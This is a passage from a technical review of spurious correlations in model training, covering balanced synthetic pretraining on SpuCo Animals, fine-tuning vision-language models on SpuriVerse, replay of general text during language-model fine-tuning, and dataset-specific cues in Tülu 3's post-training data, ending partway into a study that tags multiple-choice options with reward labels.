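Their method first trains a network on artificial images with equal numbers in every group, then fine-tunes it on the real, biased images. Within each stage, all the images come from the same source, so the source cannot help to predict the label. They tested this on SpuCo Animals, a set of dog and bird photographs with misleading backgrounds. The results are averages over several strengths of correlation:

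| Training data | Worst-group accuracy on real images |
|---|---|
| Real only | 30.6% |
| Balanced artificial only | 51.2% |
| Real and a balanced artificial set, mixed | 48.9% |
| Real and enough artificial images to equalise the groups, mixed | 59.5% |
| Real, then balanced artificial | 59.6% |
| Balanced artificial, then real | 72.6% |

The network trained on real images mixed with a balanced artificial set had a worst-group accuracy of 80.7% on artificial images and 48.9% on real ones. This gap would be expected if the network used the background mainly on real images, though artificial images may also be easier to classify. Training in separate stages gave a smaller gap, with 89.2% on artificial images and 72.6% on real ones.

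Using the balanced data in the final stage, as last-layer retraining does, was 13 points worse here than using it earlier, probably because the network overfitted to artificial images.

The benefit survives fine-tuning on biased data, which is perhaps surprising because Cohen-Wang and colleagues found that pretraining gave little protection against a correlation in the fine-tuning set. One possible reason is that the first stage here teaches the same task, so the network already classifies most real images correctly before fine-tuning and is less likely to learn the shortcut.

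Some of the benefit comes from the extra training rather than the balance. On a celebrity-face dataset, worst-group accuracy was 58.9% without artificial images, 69.6% with artificial images that had the same bias as the real ones, and 82.3% with balanced artificial images. Developers also have to know the spurious feature in advance, and the image generator has to produce the missing combinations reliably.

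Qraitem and colleagues did not test the method on hospital data. Training on one hospital's X-rays and then the other's would prevent the network from using the hospital to predict disease within either stage. But the network would end up adjusted to the second hospital's disease rate, so if the disease is rarer there, it could miss more cases at the first.

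## Vision-language models fine-tuned on misleading images

In the earlier cases, researchers knew the spurious feature in advance and could count how often it matched the label. Vision-language models answer questions about all kinds of images, and nobody has a full list of the cues they rely on. In *Escaping the SpuriVerse*, Yang, Lee and colleagues therefore started from a model's mistakes. They built a benchmark, SpuriVerse, covering 124 kinds of misleading cue, then fine-tuned two models on different mixtures of misleading and ordinary questions.

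### Finding the misleading cues

The search had four steps:

1. Yang and colleagues gave the OpenAI model GPT-4o 55,911 multiple-choice questions from four existing benchmarks. It got 11,225 wrong.
2. They asked GPT-4o which features of the image might explain each mistake, which left 1,717 candidates. Two members of the team reviewed these and accepted 194.
3. For each one, GPT-4o wrote two scene descriptions with the same right answer, one with the misleading feature and one without. For a question about the weather, these might be a sunny street with and without someone holding an umbrella. Stable Diffusion made ten images from each description.
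4. They tested three models on these images and kept a cue if it lowered at least one model's accuracy by 30 points or more. This left 124.

The last step is the most convincing because it compares similar scenes with and without the cue. But 30 points is only three images out of ten. If answers were independent coin tosses, a cue with no effect would pass about 35% of the time. Real answers probably vary less, since the ten images show similar scenes, but a few of the 124 cues may have passed by chance.

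The benchmark also covers more than correlations in the usual sense. In about a third of the cases, the misleading cue is an object that usually appears alongside something else, as when a model decides that a person walking with ski poles is skiing. In another 37%, the model is distracted by the most prominent thing in the picture, such as a figure jumping in the centre when the question is about someone sitting in the corner.

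SpuriVerse and its comparison data form three sets:

- The *anchors* are the 124 original questions with their real images.
- The *spurious* set contains 1,240 artificial images with the misleading cue, ten per anchor. Each uses its anchor's question and answer options.
- The *non-spurious* set contains 1,240 random questions from the same four benchmarks.

The non-spurious questions are better described as ordinary. Their images also contain umbrellas, but mostly in the rain, where the umbrella suggests the right answer. These questions serve as the original-distribution data.

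In the NeurIPS version of *Escaping the SpuriVerse*, the best of the 15 models tested scored 35.0% on the anchors, below the 40.7% expected from random guessing. The same 15 models scored between 68% and 85% on ordinary questions. The anchor scores are low partly because the anchors were selected from questions that GPT-4o had already got wrong.

### What each mixture did

Yang and colleagues fine-tuned two open models, Llama-3.2-11B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B, on 70% of the cues, used 10% to decide when to stop, and tested on the remaining 20%. The mixed set simply combines the artificial misleading images with an equal number of ordinary questions. The table gives average accuracy over five random splits of the data, with the spread across splits after the ± sign:

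| Fine-tuned on | Llama, anchors | Llama, ordinary | Qwen, anchors | Qwen, ordinary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 41.6% ± 6.5 | 73.4% ± 3.4 | 35.2% ± 3.0 | 81.2% ± 1.8 |
| Ordinary questions | 48.8% ± 6.4 | 71.2% ± 2.2 | 34.4% ± 4.1 | 79.8% ± 2.4 |
| Anchors | 59.2% ± 7.8 | 66.5% ± 3.7 | 45.6% ± 7.0 | 81.4% ± 2.9 |
| Artificial misleading images | 80.0% ± 9.1 | 56.8% ± 2.1 | 78.4% ± 3.2 | 67.2% ± 3.7 |
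| Mixed | 71.2% ± 3.9 | 64.7% ± 1.1 | 64.8% ± 6.4 | 74.5% ± 2.6 |

Training on misleading images alone roughly doubled accuracy on the anchors but lowered accuracy on ordinary questions by 14 to 17 points. Adding ordinary questions to the training data recovered about half of that loss, but reduced the gain on the anchors by about a quarter for Llama and about a third for Qwen.

The best mixture depends on the goal. Judged by the lower of its two scores, Llama did best with the mixed set (64.7%, compared with 56.8% for misleading images alone), while Qwen did slightly better with misleading images alone (67.2%, compared with 64.8% for the mixed set). Mixed fine-tuning would beat no fine-tuning on average accuracy only if misleading questions made up more than about a fifth of all questions. The team accepted only 194 of the 55,911 source questions (0.35%) as misleading, although other models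 may be misled by cues that do not mislead GPT-4o.

### Why the original data works in reverse

The narrow set here consists entirely of exceptions, unlike the usual narrow set, which contains a correlation that developers hope original data will break. Every training image contains a cue that suggests a wrong answer, so a model can lower its training error by treating the cue as evidence *against* that answer, much as the two-feature classifier gives the background a negative weight when exceptions dominate. Adding ordinary questions brings back cases where the cue is right, which restores ordinary accuracy but loses some of the robustness to misleading cues.

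The results of mixed training are roughly what the two-feature model predicts. Suppose a typical cue is right in 95% of ordinary images and never right in the misleading ones. In an equal mixture it is right 47.5% of the time, so the best rule almost ignores it and does about equally well on both kinds of question. For both Llama and Qwen, the gap between anchor and ordinary accuracy was smallest after mixed training, at 6 and 10 points respectively, compared with 32 and 46 points without fine-tuning.

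Mixed training could have failed if the models had learned to tell the two datasets apart by whether an image was artificial, since the misleading training images are artificial and the ordinary ones are mostly photographs. The anchors are misleading but real images, so they test for this. After mixed training, Llama scored 71.2% on the anchors and 68.9% on new artificial images, and Qwen scored 64.8% and 64.6%. Neither model seems to have relied on the difference, even though it was probably easy to detect.

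### Varying the share of misleading images

The mixed set is twice as large as either of its parts, so Yang and colleagues also ran a sweep with the total size fixed. They set aside 20% of the cues for testing and kept from 0% to 100% of the rest, in steps of 20 points. They replaced each dropped cue's ten artificial images with ten random questions from its anchor's benchmark. As the share of misleading images rose, accuracy rose on the anchors and the artificial images but fell on ordinary questions.

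The training and test sets contain different cues. The ten images for each cue share a question and an answer, so a model trained on eight of them could answer the other two from memory. The model is therefore tested on misleading features it has not been trained on. This is a harder test than Waterbirds, where the background misleads in the same way in training and testing.

Yang and colleagues conclude that more diverse cues improve generalisation. That is plausible, but in the sweep the number of different cues and the share of misleading images rise together. Separating their effects would require a comparison such as 20 cues with 50 images each against 100 cues with 10 images each.

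### What the models may have learned

Yang and colleagues take the trade-off as a sign that models' ordinary accuracy depends on shortcuts. On this view, fine-tuning teaches models a general skill of looking at the whole scene instead of the dominant cue, and ordinary accuracy falls because the cues were usually right, as in the two-feature classifier.

The models may instead have learned to avoid the obvious answer. Every cue in the misleading set suggests a wrong answer. A model could learn to identify that answer and choose another, and this habit would carry over to new cues just as well as looking carefully at the image would. Splitting the data by cue therefore can't distinguish between the two explanations.

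Researchers have seen this happen on VQA-CP, an older benchmark that tests whether models answer questions about images by guessing the usual answer. Its designers made the common answers differ between training and test data. *On the Value of Out-of-Distribution Testing* (2020) shows that the answer frequencies in the two sets are nearly inverted, so methods could score well by preferring answers that were rare in training. Crude tricks, such as always rejecting the model's first choice or guessing at random from the inverted frequencies, could beat the best published methods on some types of question. Methods that did well on VQA-CP also lost accuracy on data like their training set.

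The table gives some support to the alternative. If the models had merely stopped using the cues, they should have done about equally well whether the cue was right or wrong, provided the questions were otherwise equally hard. After training on misleading images alone, Llama did 23 points better on the anchors than on ordinary questions, and Qwen did 11 points better. That suggests overcorrection, though the anchors may be easier once a model stops using the cue.

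Both explanations may be partly right. If mixed training brings the models close to ignoring the cues, the resulting drop in ordinary accuracy (9 points for Llama and 7 for Qwen) is a rough estimate of how much the shortcuts had added to that accuracy. The further drop from leaving out the ordinary questions (8 and 7 points) would then be due to overcorrection. This split assumes that the two-feature analogy holds, and it ignores any general damage from training on artificial images with fewer than 90 different questions.

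Other results suggest that models can rely less on misleading cues with little loss of ordinary accuracy. Yang and colleagues used a prompt that warned the models about spurious features and asked them to describe any before answering. On the anchors, this raised Llama's accuracy from 35.5% to 50.0% and Qwen's from 37.9% to 51.6%. Ordinary accuracy hardly changed for Llama and rose by two points for Qwen. In *Unbiased Visual Reasoning with Controlled Visual Inputs*, Ye, Li and colleagues (2025) had a separate language model ask Qwen about simple visible facts and then choose the answer itself. After training the language model, they raised accuracy on SpuriVerse from 37.5% to 53.8% and accuracy on an ordinary benchmark by one point.

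This evidence counts against a fixed trade-off but doesn't refute Yang and colleagues' interpretation. Describing the scene or asking more questions about it may help a model identify the right answer more easily, which would make up for what it loses by ignoring the cue.

A more direct test would use images in which the cue points to the correct answer, such as umbrellas in the rain. A model that had learned to use the rest of the image would still answer "rainy", while one that had learned to avoid the obvious answer would not.

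### The position of the right answer

Part of the gain may also come from a simpler shortcut, the position of the right answer. Ye and colleagues found that more than 60% of the right answers in SpuriVerse are option B. A model that always chose B would beat every model in the original evaluation without looking at the images. Yang and colleagues do not describe shuffling the options, so fine-tuning on SpuriVerse may have taught a preference for B that also helped on the held-out cues.

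Such a preference could produce the same trade-off. It would lower accuracy on ordinary questions if their answers are more evenly spread, and adding ordinary questions to the training data would weaken the preference. It can't be the whole explanation, since both models scored well above 60% on the anchors after training on the artificial images.

Ye and colleagues fine-tuned Llama on 641 questions from other datasets, and its SpuriVerse score rose from 39.6% to 50.2%. When they shuffled the answer options, the fine-tuned model scored 40.2% and the original model 39.8%, so almost the entire gain had come from the order of the options. Repeating the mixing experiments with shuffled options would show how much of their gain remains.

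### How precise the results are

Each test split contains only about 25 anchors, so one question changes the score by about four percentage points. Results vary by up to nine points across splits, and the splits aren't independent because they all draw on the same 124 cues. Even so, the gains of 38 and 43 points from training on misleading images are far too large to be noise.

The smaller differences are less certain. Llama's drop from 80.0% to 71.2% on the anchors when ordinary questions were added is about the size of the spread. Qwen's drop of 13.6 points is clearer, and the recovery in ordinary accuracy is well outside the spread for both models. Based on the third row of the table, Qwen may gain about ten points on the anchors without losing ordinary accuracy by training on fewer than 90 real examples, but this needs more testing because the spread is seven points.

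The baseline score also differs between versions of the paper. Without fine-tuning, Llama scored 37.9% on the full set of anchors in the first version and 25.3% in the published one, which averages repeated runs. Both fine-tuned models are small by current standards, and Yang and colleagues compressed their weights to save memory and trained only a small set of added weights. All the questions are multiple choice, so the results may not apply to models that describe images freely.

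### How newer models do

Models from 2026 still make mistakes on misleading images. In *CounterCount*, Alzahrani, Bin Hemid and colleagues (2026) edited pictures of familiar things to give one feature an unusual count, such as a rabbit with four ears, and asked models to count that feature. Average accuracy across 16 models fell from 91.6% on the ordinary pictures to 49.5% on the edited ones, while people's accuracy fell only from 98.9% to 97.5%. About three quarters of the models' mistakes on edited pictures gave the usual count, so most of these mistakes came from relying on how the thing usually looks instead of on the picture.

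Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 had the highest accuracy on ordinary pictures, 96.9%, but scored 47.5% on the edited ones, compared with 64.6% for the open model Gemma-4-31B. Alzahrani and colleagues mostly ran the models with reasoning switched off, so the scores may understate what the models can do. Switching reasoning on for four open models added about four points, as did a warning that some images were altered.

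Newer tests of general vision also find gaps. *HumanSightBench* (2026) reports that current models are consistently weak on visual tasks that people find easy. *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026) classified 8,573 failures from 24 models and attributed 53% to visual perception and only 5% to abstract reasoning. Neither test isolates misleading cues, but poor perception makes such cues more useful, as when a model that can't clearly detect rain relies on umbrellas instead.

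*Partition-Aware Unlearning for Removing Spurious Correlations in Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) fine-tunes models as recent as Qwen3.5-9B on two sets of images. In one version, the first set shows an object without its usual surroundings, and training rewards the model for recognising it. The second set shows the surroundings without the object, and training penalises answers that wrongly report the object as present. Shortcut errors fell, and overall performance held steady or improved in most tests.

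That version leaves out images that show the object in its usual surroundings, so in its training data the object is always absent from those surroundings. SpuriVerse's misleading set has the same imbalance, yet here overall performance mostly held up. The results aren't directly comparable because the tests were different, and many of them checked whether a model mentions objects that aren't in the picture. But they suggest that training on misleading images doesn't have to cause a loss like the 14 to 17 points on SpuriVerse.

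## Replaying general text while fine-tuning language models

In experiments by Kotha and Liang, replaying general text during fine-tuning made language models better at the new task when narrow data was scarce. This happened even though the general text competed with the narrow data for training time and posed a different kind of task. The ordinary questions in the SpuriVerse mixtures, by contrast, posed the same kind of task as the misleading ones.

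Kotha and Liang and the related studies of self-generated replay, early exposure and sample choice measured loss and accuracy on the new task and on general text. None of them measured reliance on a spurious feature, so their results are evidence only about whether mixing hurts performance.

### Replay as a remedy for forgetting

Replay began as a way to stop neural networks from forgetting earlier tasks. *Improved Supervised Fine-Tuning for Large Language Models to Mitigate Catastrophic Forgetting* (2025) traces it to Robins, who in 1995 proposed showing a network data from those tasks again while it learned a new one. Later methods stored a sample of the old examples or used a generative model to imitate them. The *Jupiter-N Technical Report* (2026) describes combining the two approaches by fine-tuning the open model Nemotron 3 Super on a mixture that included some of its original training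 data and answers the unmodified model had written to general prompts.

A little replay can be enough. Béthune and colleagues fine-tuned models with 41 million to 1.27 billion parameters on twelve kinds of text, drawing between 0% and 5% of the training data from the pretraining set. A mix fraction of 1% prevented most of the forgetting and barely changed the loss on the new text. They fitted the rise in loss on general text with the formula

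forgetting = *A* *D*^*β* / ((1 + *Bp*)*N*)^*α* + *E*

where *D* is the number of distinct fine-tuning tokens (words or pieces of words), *N* is the number of parameters and *p* is the mix fraction. The other constants depend on the kind of text. According to this formula, replay protects a model as much as making it 1 + *Bp* times larger would. With their fitted constants, 1% replay is equivalent to a model about 4 times larger when the new text is Wikipedia, and about 92 times larger when it is mathematical exercises, which differ much more from web text.

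Béthune and colleagues also found that mixing in general text sometimes slightly improved performance on the fine-tuning domain. With 900,000 tokens of company emails, the loss on new emails was lowest when the mix included some general text, especially for small models.

### Gains on the new task

Kotha and Liang studied this benefit with much larger amounts of replay, mostly between 25% and 87.5% of fine-tuning steps. They pretrained models with 150 million parameters on C4, a collection of web text, then fine-tuned them on 4 million tokens from one of three sources: Flan (instructions with answers), FineMath (mathematics) or StarCoder (code). Pretraining and fine-tuning together always totalled 4 billion tokens, so adding replay to fine-tuning shortened pretraining. The replayed C4 text had not been used in pretraining, so any benefit did not come from repeating passages.

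For a fair comparison, they first tuned ordinary fine-tuning, including its learning rate and the number of passes through the target data. The models could repeat the data up to 64 times before they overfitted. Since a small drop in loss is hard to interpret, Kotha and Liang converted it into *data efficiency*:

1. They trained models by a fixed reference method on 4, 8, 16, 32 and 64 million target tokens, and fitted a curve of the form *aD*^*b* + *c* to the resulting losses.
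2. For each method they wanted to compare, they found the amount of data *D* at which the curve reached that method's loss.
3. They divided this amount for fine-tuning with replay by the amount for fine-tuning without it.

A data efficiency of 1.87 therefore means that ordinary fine-tuning would need 1.87 times as much target data to reach the same loss. The first column of results below shows the gain from replay in ordinary fine-tuning. The other two use a stronger baseline, in which a single learning-rate schedule covers both stages and the rate falls sharply at the end:

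| Target data | Replay, ordinary fine-tuning | Replay, single schedule | Replay and some target data in pretraining, single schedule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flan | 1.87× | 2.06× | 4.80× |
| FineMath | 1.49× | 1.85× | 2.49× |
| StarCoder | 1.09× | 1.53× | 1.53× |

(One figure caption in the paper gives the 1.87 and 2.06 to FineMath, but the results section gives them to Flan.)

In ordinary fine-tuning, replay made 4 million tokens of Flan as effective as about 7.5 million without it, but 4 million tokens of StarCoder's code only as effective as about 4.4 million. Code also tolerated less replay than Flan or FineMath, perhaps because C4 excludes it. The learning-rate schedule mattered more than replay. Switching to the single schedule increased data efficiency by 2.77 times for Flan, 6.37 times for FineMath and 9.92 times for StarCoder. But most developers can't make this switch, because it requires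 a model from before the final drop in the learning rate, and companies usually release only the finished model.

The benefit of replay also depended on how rare the target data was in pretraining. When all the StarCoder data came at the end, choosing the right replay fraction mattered. When three quarters of it had already appeared during pretraining, replay no longer helped and sometimes did harm. The results for Flan and FineMath were similar.

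### Tests on larger models

Kotha and Liang then fine-tuned 8-billion-parameter Llama models on two kinds of data that are probably rare in pretraining. For web navigation, they used recorded demonstrations from WebLINX, a benchmark for models that operate websites. Accuracy was 32.86% without replay, and mixing in general instruction-following data raised it by up to 4.5%. The benchmark measures accuracy offline, not by whether models complete tasks on live websites.

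Replaying general instructions helped more than replaying demonstrations from another web-navigation dataset. This result fits better with the idea that replay keeps the model close to what it learned before fine-tuning than with the idea that replay mainly provides extra practice at similar tasks. If practice were the main benefit, the web-navigation demonstrations should have helped more.

When Kotha and Liang fine-tuned on 200 million tokens of Basque, replaying general web text raised accuracy on a Basque commonsense reasoning test by up to 2%. Replay improved loss less when they used more Basque text, as one would expect if it makes up for a shortage of data, but it still improved accuracy at both amounts they tried (40 million and 200 million tokens).

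### How replay can help with scarce data

Kotha and Liang offer two possible explanations. The first is that loss spikes during the first steps of fine-tuning, when the kind of text the model is trained on suddenly changes. Replay makes the change less abrupt and gives the model more steps to recover. They say this needs more testing.

The second is overfitting, which they illustrate with a linear regression on 400 features. The correct weights for the new task differ slightly from those for the old one, and the new examples contain noise. With fewer examples than features, the regression fits the noise and can do worse than guessing. Adding examples from the old task greatly reduces this error.

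In the same regression, however, a well-chosen penalty on large changes to the weights worked much better than replay. Kotha and Liang tried weight decay, the closest standard equivalent in language models, but it did not match replay. This may be because weight decay pulls weights towards zero, while the penalty in the regression pulls them towards their pretrained values. A better form of regularisation might therefore achieve the same gain as replay without any general text.

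If replay works by reducing overfitting, the gain is compatible with the loss of in-distribution accuracy in the two-feature classifier. That calculation assumed that training finds the best rule for the data exactly, which a model repeating 4 million tokens dozens of times does not do. A simple example with one weight shows both effects. Suppose fine-tuning should move the weight from 0, its pretrained value, to 1. An estimate from the narrow data alone is right on average but has variance *v*, which falls as the data grows. General text favours 0. If a share *ρ* of the training is on general text, and both kinds of data pull equally hard, minimising the average squared error multiplies the narrow estimate by 1 − *ρ*. The expected squared error on the new task is then

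*ρ*² + (1 − *ρ*)²*v*

The first term is the cost of holding the weight back, and the second is the remaining noise.

| Amount of narrow data | Variance *v* | Error without replay | Error with 20% replay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| Ten times as much | 0.025 | 0.025 | 0.056 |
| Unlimited | 0 | 0 | 0.04 |

With little fine-tuning data, replay removes more error than it adds. With ten times as much data, the same replay fraction more than doubles the error. The best fraction is *v*/(*d*² + *v*), where *d* is the distance the weight has to move, so it should be smaller for tasks further from the pretraining data. Kotha and Liang saw this difference between Flan and code.

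The example does not explain why replay stops helping once the target data has been included in pretraining. Earlier exposure should bring the weight closer to 1, which would make more replay worthwhile. The loss spike is a better explanation, since the start of fine-tuning is a smaller change for a model already trained on the target data. There is also less target data left to repeat at the end.

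### When replay costs accuracy on the new task

The example also assumes that both tasks use the same weight. A model with enough spare capacity could learn the new task separately, and replay would then have no downside, even with unlimited data. In *Forgetting in Language Models*, Marek, Cho and colleagues (2026) pretrained two models with 6 million parameters, one on 20 tokens per parameter and the other on 17,000, then fine-tuned both on Spanish while penalising changes to their predictions on general text. The briefly trained model improved at Spanish without getting worse at English. The heavily trained model was close to the limit of what it could store, so it could improve at Spanish only by getting worse at English.

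Because of this, replay can't reduce forgetting below a certain level. A stronger penalty preserved more of the earlier knowledge, but it kept small or heavily trained models from reaching the target loss on Spanish. In these models, performance suffers on whichever task has less weight in training. Larger models forgot less, but replay reduced forgetting more than increasing model size did.

Replay can also reduce accuracy by taking up training tokens. *Replay on Demand* (Thede, Chen and colleagues, 2026) adapted models with 4 to 12 billion parameters to legal text and to German, keeping the total number of training tokens fixed. More replay reduced forgetting but left the models less well adapted to the new text. Kotha and Liang instead added replay on top of the target data and shortened pretraining, so the two results are compatible. General text can make training on scarce data more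 effective, but it is a poor substitute for new data that developers could have used instead.

### Replay data written by the model

When developers lack the original data, a language model can write text that resembles it. Marek and colleagues sampled such text from a model before fine-tuning and used it in two ways. One was to train on the samples as usual. The other was to use them to penalize the *KL divergence*, a measure of the difference between the original and fine-tuned models' next-token probabilities.

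They tested this on a 205-million-parameter model pretrained on educational web text and fine-tuned on 10 million tokens of mathematics. With the penalty, self-generated text prevented forgetting about as well as real pretraining text. Ordinary training on replayed text was only slightly worse. Replay also allowed a higher learning rate, which speeds up fine-tuning but normally causes more forgetting. A low learning rate does not completely solve the problem of forgetting. Awasthi, Gupta and colleagues prove in *Local Edits, Global Spillover* that, under certain conditions, fine-tuning on a few examples must change a model's outputs elsewhere even if its weights hardly move.

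Marek and colleagues had models that already follow instructions generate their own replay text, starting from only the marker that begins a document. They fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct on Verilog, a language for describing computer hardware, and compared replaying the model's own text with replaying a public substitute for its pretraining data. The KL penalty almost eliminated forgetting with either kind of text. Ordinary training on the substitute text caused more forgetting than no replay, probably because the model had to learn another unfamiliar kind of text. So a public text collection may help a model learn a new task, as it did for Basque, without preserving its old abilities well.

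Shi, Kou and Zhou (2026) found in *InstructReplay* that the kind of text the model writes also matters. They fine-tuned three models with about 3 to 4 billion parameters on 9,600 questions and short answers about recent biomedical research or engineering. Scores fell by an average of 35 points on four tests that require written answers, but hardly changed on a multiple-choice knowledge test scored by the probability of each option. The models had started to answer everything briefly, and their median answer on an instruction-following test shrank from 190 words to 20. One model wrote a single sentence when asked for a letter encouraging a friend to vote.

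To prevent this, Shi and colleagues had each original model answer 9,600 general instructions, then used a KL penalty on those answers during fine-tuning. The table shows averages over three models and two subjects. General decline is the average loss across all five tests, including the multiple-choice one:

| Replay data | Gain on new facts | General decline |
|---|---|---|
| None | 15.2 points | 28.1 points |
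| The narrow set's own answers | 14.0 points | 20.6 points |
| Text generated without a prompt | 15.6 points | 9.2 points |
| The model's answers to general instructions | 15.5 points | 2.4 points |

Replay did not clearly impair learning of the new facts. Each model saw the same narrow examples in every case, and replay only added to them. The comparison with unprompted text may be unfair to Marek and colleagues' method, because Shi and colleagues used their own training settings, including a penalty weight of 0.25, whereas Marek and colleagues had used 10 in their mathematics experiment.

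Short answers were an incidental trait of the narrow fine-tuning set, and replay mostly kept this trait from spreading to unrelated prompts. This result is the closest any of this research comes to spurious correlations, but it concerns how the models answer general questions, not which cues they use to answer questions about biomedicine.

Like replay of biased original data, self-generated replay would also tend to preserve any shortcut that the original model already used.

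### Showing the model the new data earlier

A developer who controls pretraining can also include some of the specialised data from the start. Feng, Ghosal and colleagues (2026), in *Early Data Exposure Improves Robustness to Subsequent Fine-Tuning*, tested whether this makes a skill last longer. They pretrained models with 135 million parameters on web text, trained them on a second dataset such as music, then fine-tuned them on a third such as chemistry. For some models, the pretraining data also included part or all of the second dataset.

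Early exposure barely changed the loss on music immediately after the second stage. After the chemistry stage, however, the models with early exposure had forgotten less of the music, an advantage that ordinary tests before release would not have detected.

In another experiment, every model was trained on each piece of music data exactly once, either during pretraining or in the second stage. Moving more of this data into pretraining worsened results immediately after the second stage but improved retention after the later chemistry stage.

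Feng and colleagues explain this with a two-layer linear network. In their model, the network learns strong features first and never learns those that are too weak. General data lacks the features that matter only for the specialised task, so the network learns them only if pretraining includes some specialised examples. Later training cannot create the missing features, so it has to alter features that other tasks share, and the next round of fine-tuning overwrites those changes. Features specific to the specialised task would survive because the next dataset does not activate them.

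Replay during the second stage also helped the model retain the skill, and worked best when combined with early exposure. At 1 billion parameters, replay had a weaker effect on retention of the skill but still helped preserve general abilities.

Kotha and Liang's results suggest that replay can only partly replace early exposure. With the single learning-rate schedule, replay alone achieved all of the best possible gain for StarCoder, but only 67% of it for FineMath and 46% for Flan, measured on a logarithmic scale. This comparison has little practical relevance for most developers, since they start from a model that someone else has pretrained.

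### Which samples to replay

Most of these experiments chose general text at random. *MSSR* (2026) notes that early replay methods inserted old data at regular intervals, regardless of what the model was forgetting. Bai, Yeh and colleagues (2024), in *Which Pretrain Samples to Rehearse when Finetuning Pretrained Models?*, looked for *collateral damage*, their term for examples that the original model had classified correctly but the fine-tuned model got wrong.

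Checking every old example would take too long, so Bai and colleagues sorted the data into bins, for instance by class. They estimated the rate of collateral damage in each bin from the examples they were already replaying, then drew more from the worst-affected bins. With one replayed example for every ten new ones, this method did better than random replay with the same amount of computation on image classification, text classification and translation. When they fine-tuned an ImageNet model to distinguish bird species, the ImageNet classes with the most collateral damage were other birds.

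*SuRe* (2025) keeps the past examples with the highest loss, on the reasoning that these are the easiest to forget. Bai and colleagues had found a similar rule to be the best simple method for translation but the worst for classification. High loss can also mean that an example is mislabeled, so the rule probably works better on clean data.

Thede and colleagues' method also chooses how much to replay. It scores each general example by how far its loss has risen since pretraining, and each new example by how much the model still has to learn from it, as estimated from a specialist model's loss. The highest-scoring examples of both kinds form the next training batch. At first the model has forgotten nothing, so the batches are mostly new data, and replay increases as the model starts to forget. On legal text, a 12-billion-parameter model adapted as well as it did with 10% random replay, but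 its loss on general text rose by 43% less.

This result is harder to compare with the earlier one because the two studies accounted for computation differently. Bai and colleagues had tested a similar score and found it no better than random replay, because scoring examples took time that could have gone into training on them. Thede and colleagues matched the number of training tokens but did not count the computation used for scoring, and their method also needs a specialist model trained in advance.

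Choosing the new data carefully may reduce the need for replay. *Fisher-Guided Submodular Data Selection for Continual Pre-Training of Large Language Models* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) selects medical text according to which of the model's weights it would change. The method estimates how strongly the model's existing predictions depend on each weight, then picks varied documents that would teach the model something new without disrupting those predictions. For a 1.1-billion-parameter model, 1 billion selected tokens gave better medical results and less forgetting than a replay method with 10 billion tokens.

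A rule designed to prevent forgetting can miss the examples that would correct a shortcut. For example, if the original model already relied on backgrounds and misclassified a duck on a lawn, Bai and colleagues' rule would exclude that picture because the model never classified it correctly. Thede and colleagues' method would also give it a low score unless fine-tuning had made the error worse. Either method might select the picture if the original model had recognised the duck and fine-tuning had introduced the shortcut.

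## Spurious cues in language-model post-training data

The replay experiments did not measure whether a model used a shortcut. To measure that in a language model, researchers need a cue they can identify and vary in the text, such as a tag, a stock phrase or the form of a question. Several recent experiments do this with *post-training* data, the instructions and answers that developers use to turn a pretrained model into an assistant.

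### Cues that come from one dataset

Developers assemble post-training data from many datasets, each meant to teach a particular behaviour. In *Chunky Post-Training*, Murray, Qi and colleagues (2026) argue that models also learn the incidental features that set these datasets apart. They studied Tülu 3, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI with public training data. The word "elucidate" appears about 2,000 times in that data, 85% of them in one coding dataset. Tülu 3 sometimes responds to formally worded questions with unrequested code.

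They found such behaviour with a search tool called SURF:

1. A language model describes the features of real prompts in short phrases, such as "uses formal vocabulary".
2. SURF picks up to five of these descriptions, and a language model writes a prompt that fits them all.
3. The model under test answers, and a judge model scores how clearly the answer shows a chosen fault, such as contradicting a user who is right.
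4. Features of the highest-scoring prompts get more weight in the next round.

A second tool, TURF, traces a fault back to the training data. It finds the 1,000 training answers whose features most closely match those of the faulty answer, then counts the features their prompts share. For the unwanted code, 831 of the 1,000 prompts had formal vocabulary. SURF also found faults in company models from 2025. For example, a response from Claude Haiku 4.5 marked 5+8=13 as incorrect, then gave 13 as the correct answer. But TURF needs the training data, so Murray and colleagues could trace faults only in Tülu 3.

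These cues can affect accuracy. In one of Tülu 3's maths datasets, 23% of the prompts contain LaTeX typesetting code, compared with 0.07% in the other maths datasets. Most of the answers in that dataset use a Python library that Tülu 3 can't run, so the model sometimes produces false output for the library. Adding LaTeX to test problems, without changing their meaning, made the model use the library 50% more often and lowered its accuracy.

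### Changing the mix for one kind of prompt

Tülu 3 often ends its solutions to two-part maths problems with "I hope it is correct". The pattern appears in more than 100,000 training examples, and 93% of the training answers to such problems contain the phrase. To see what controls this behaviour, Murray and colleagues trained models on a grid of data mixtures, varying the number of examples with the phrase and the number of similar examples from which they had deleted it.

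Models trained on no examples with the phrase never used it, so it did not come from pretraining. In the other mixtures, models used the phrase more often when more of their training examples contained it. The training objective favors this because a language model's loss is lowest when its predicted probabilities match the frequencies in the data. If 3,000 examples have the phrase and 1,000 similar ones don't, the best prediction is a 75% chance that it appears. Adding another 1,000 examples without it would lower this to 60%.

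The added examples work because nothing in the problem indicates whether the phrase will follow. However, the phrase is only a stylistic habit, and the grid does not test whether a model can learn to use a better feature instead.

A second experiment does test this. About 250 of Tülu 3's training examples teach the model to reject false claims about inventions, as in "When did James Watt invent the airplane?" The model also learned to reject true claims in the same form, such as the claim that Benjamin Franklin invented the lightning rod. The spurious feature is the form of the question, and the core feature is whether the claim is true.

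Adding questions about real inventions, with correct answers, made models reject fewer true claims. Using fewer of the original rejections also helped. Models trained on every mixture still rejected more than 90% of false claims, so breaking the correlation did little harm. The two-feature classifier suggests that this is because the form of the question adds little information if a pretrained model can already tell which claims are true.

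The rest of the training data also affected how often models rejected true claims. The 250 examples belong to a dataset of about 11,000 prompts that teach the model to push back against users, and leaving that dataset out of the rest of the training data lowered the rejection rate. How many correlation-breaking examples developers need may therefore depend on the other training data.

Preference training and reinforcement learning, the later stages of Tülu 3's training, strengthened some of the learned associations and weakened others, but generally did not remove them. The associations appeared in all three sizes of the model, from 8 billion to 405 billion parameters.

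### A planted cue that is sometimes wrong

Jia and Wu (2026), in *Correct Labels Are Not Enough*, added a cue to multiple-choice questions and varied how often it marked the right option. They fine-tuned three open models with 8 or 9 billion parameters on questions with the tag "(Reward: 5)" beside the right option and "(Reward: 0)" beside the others. Every training answer was correct.

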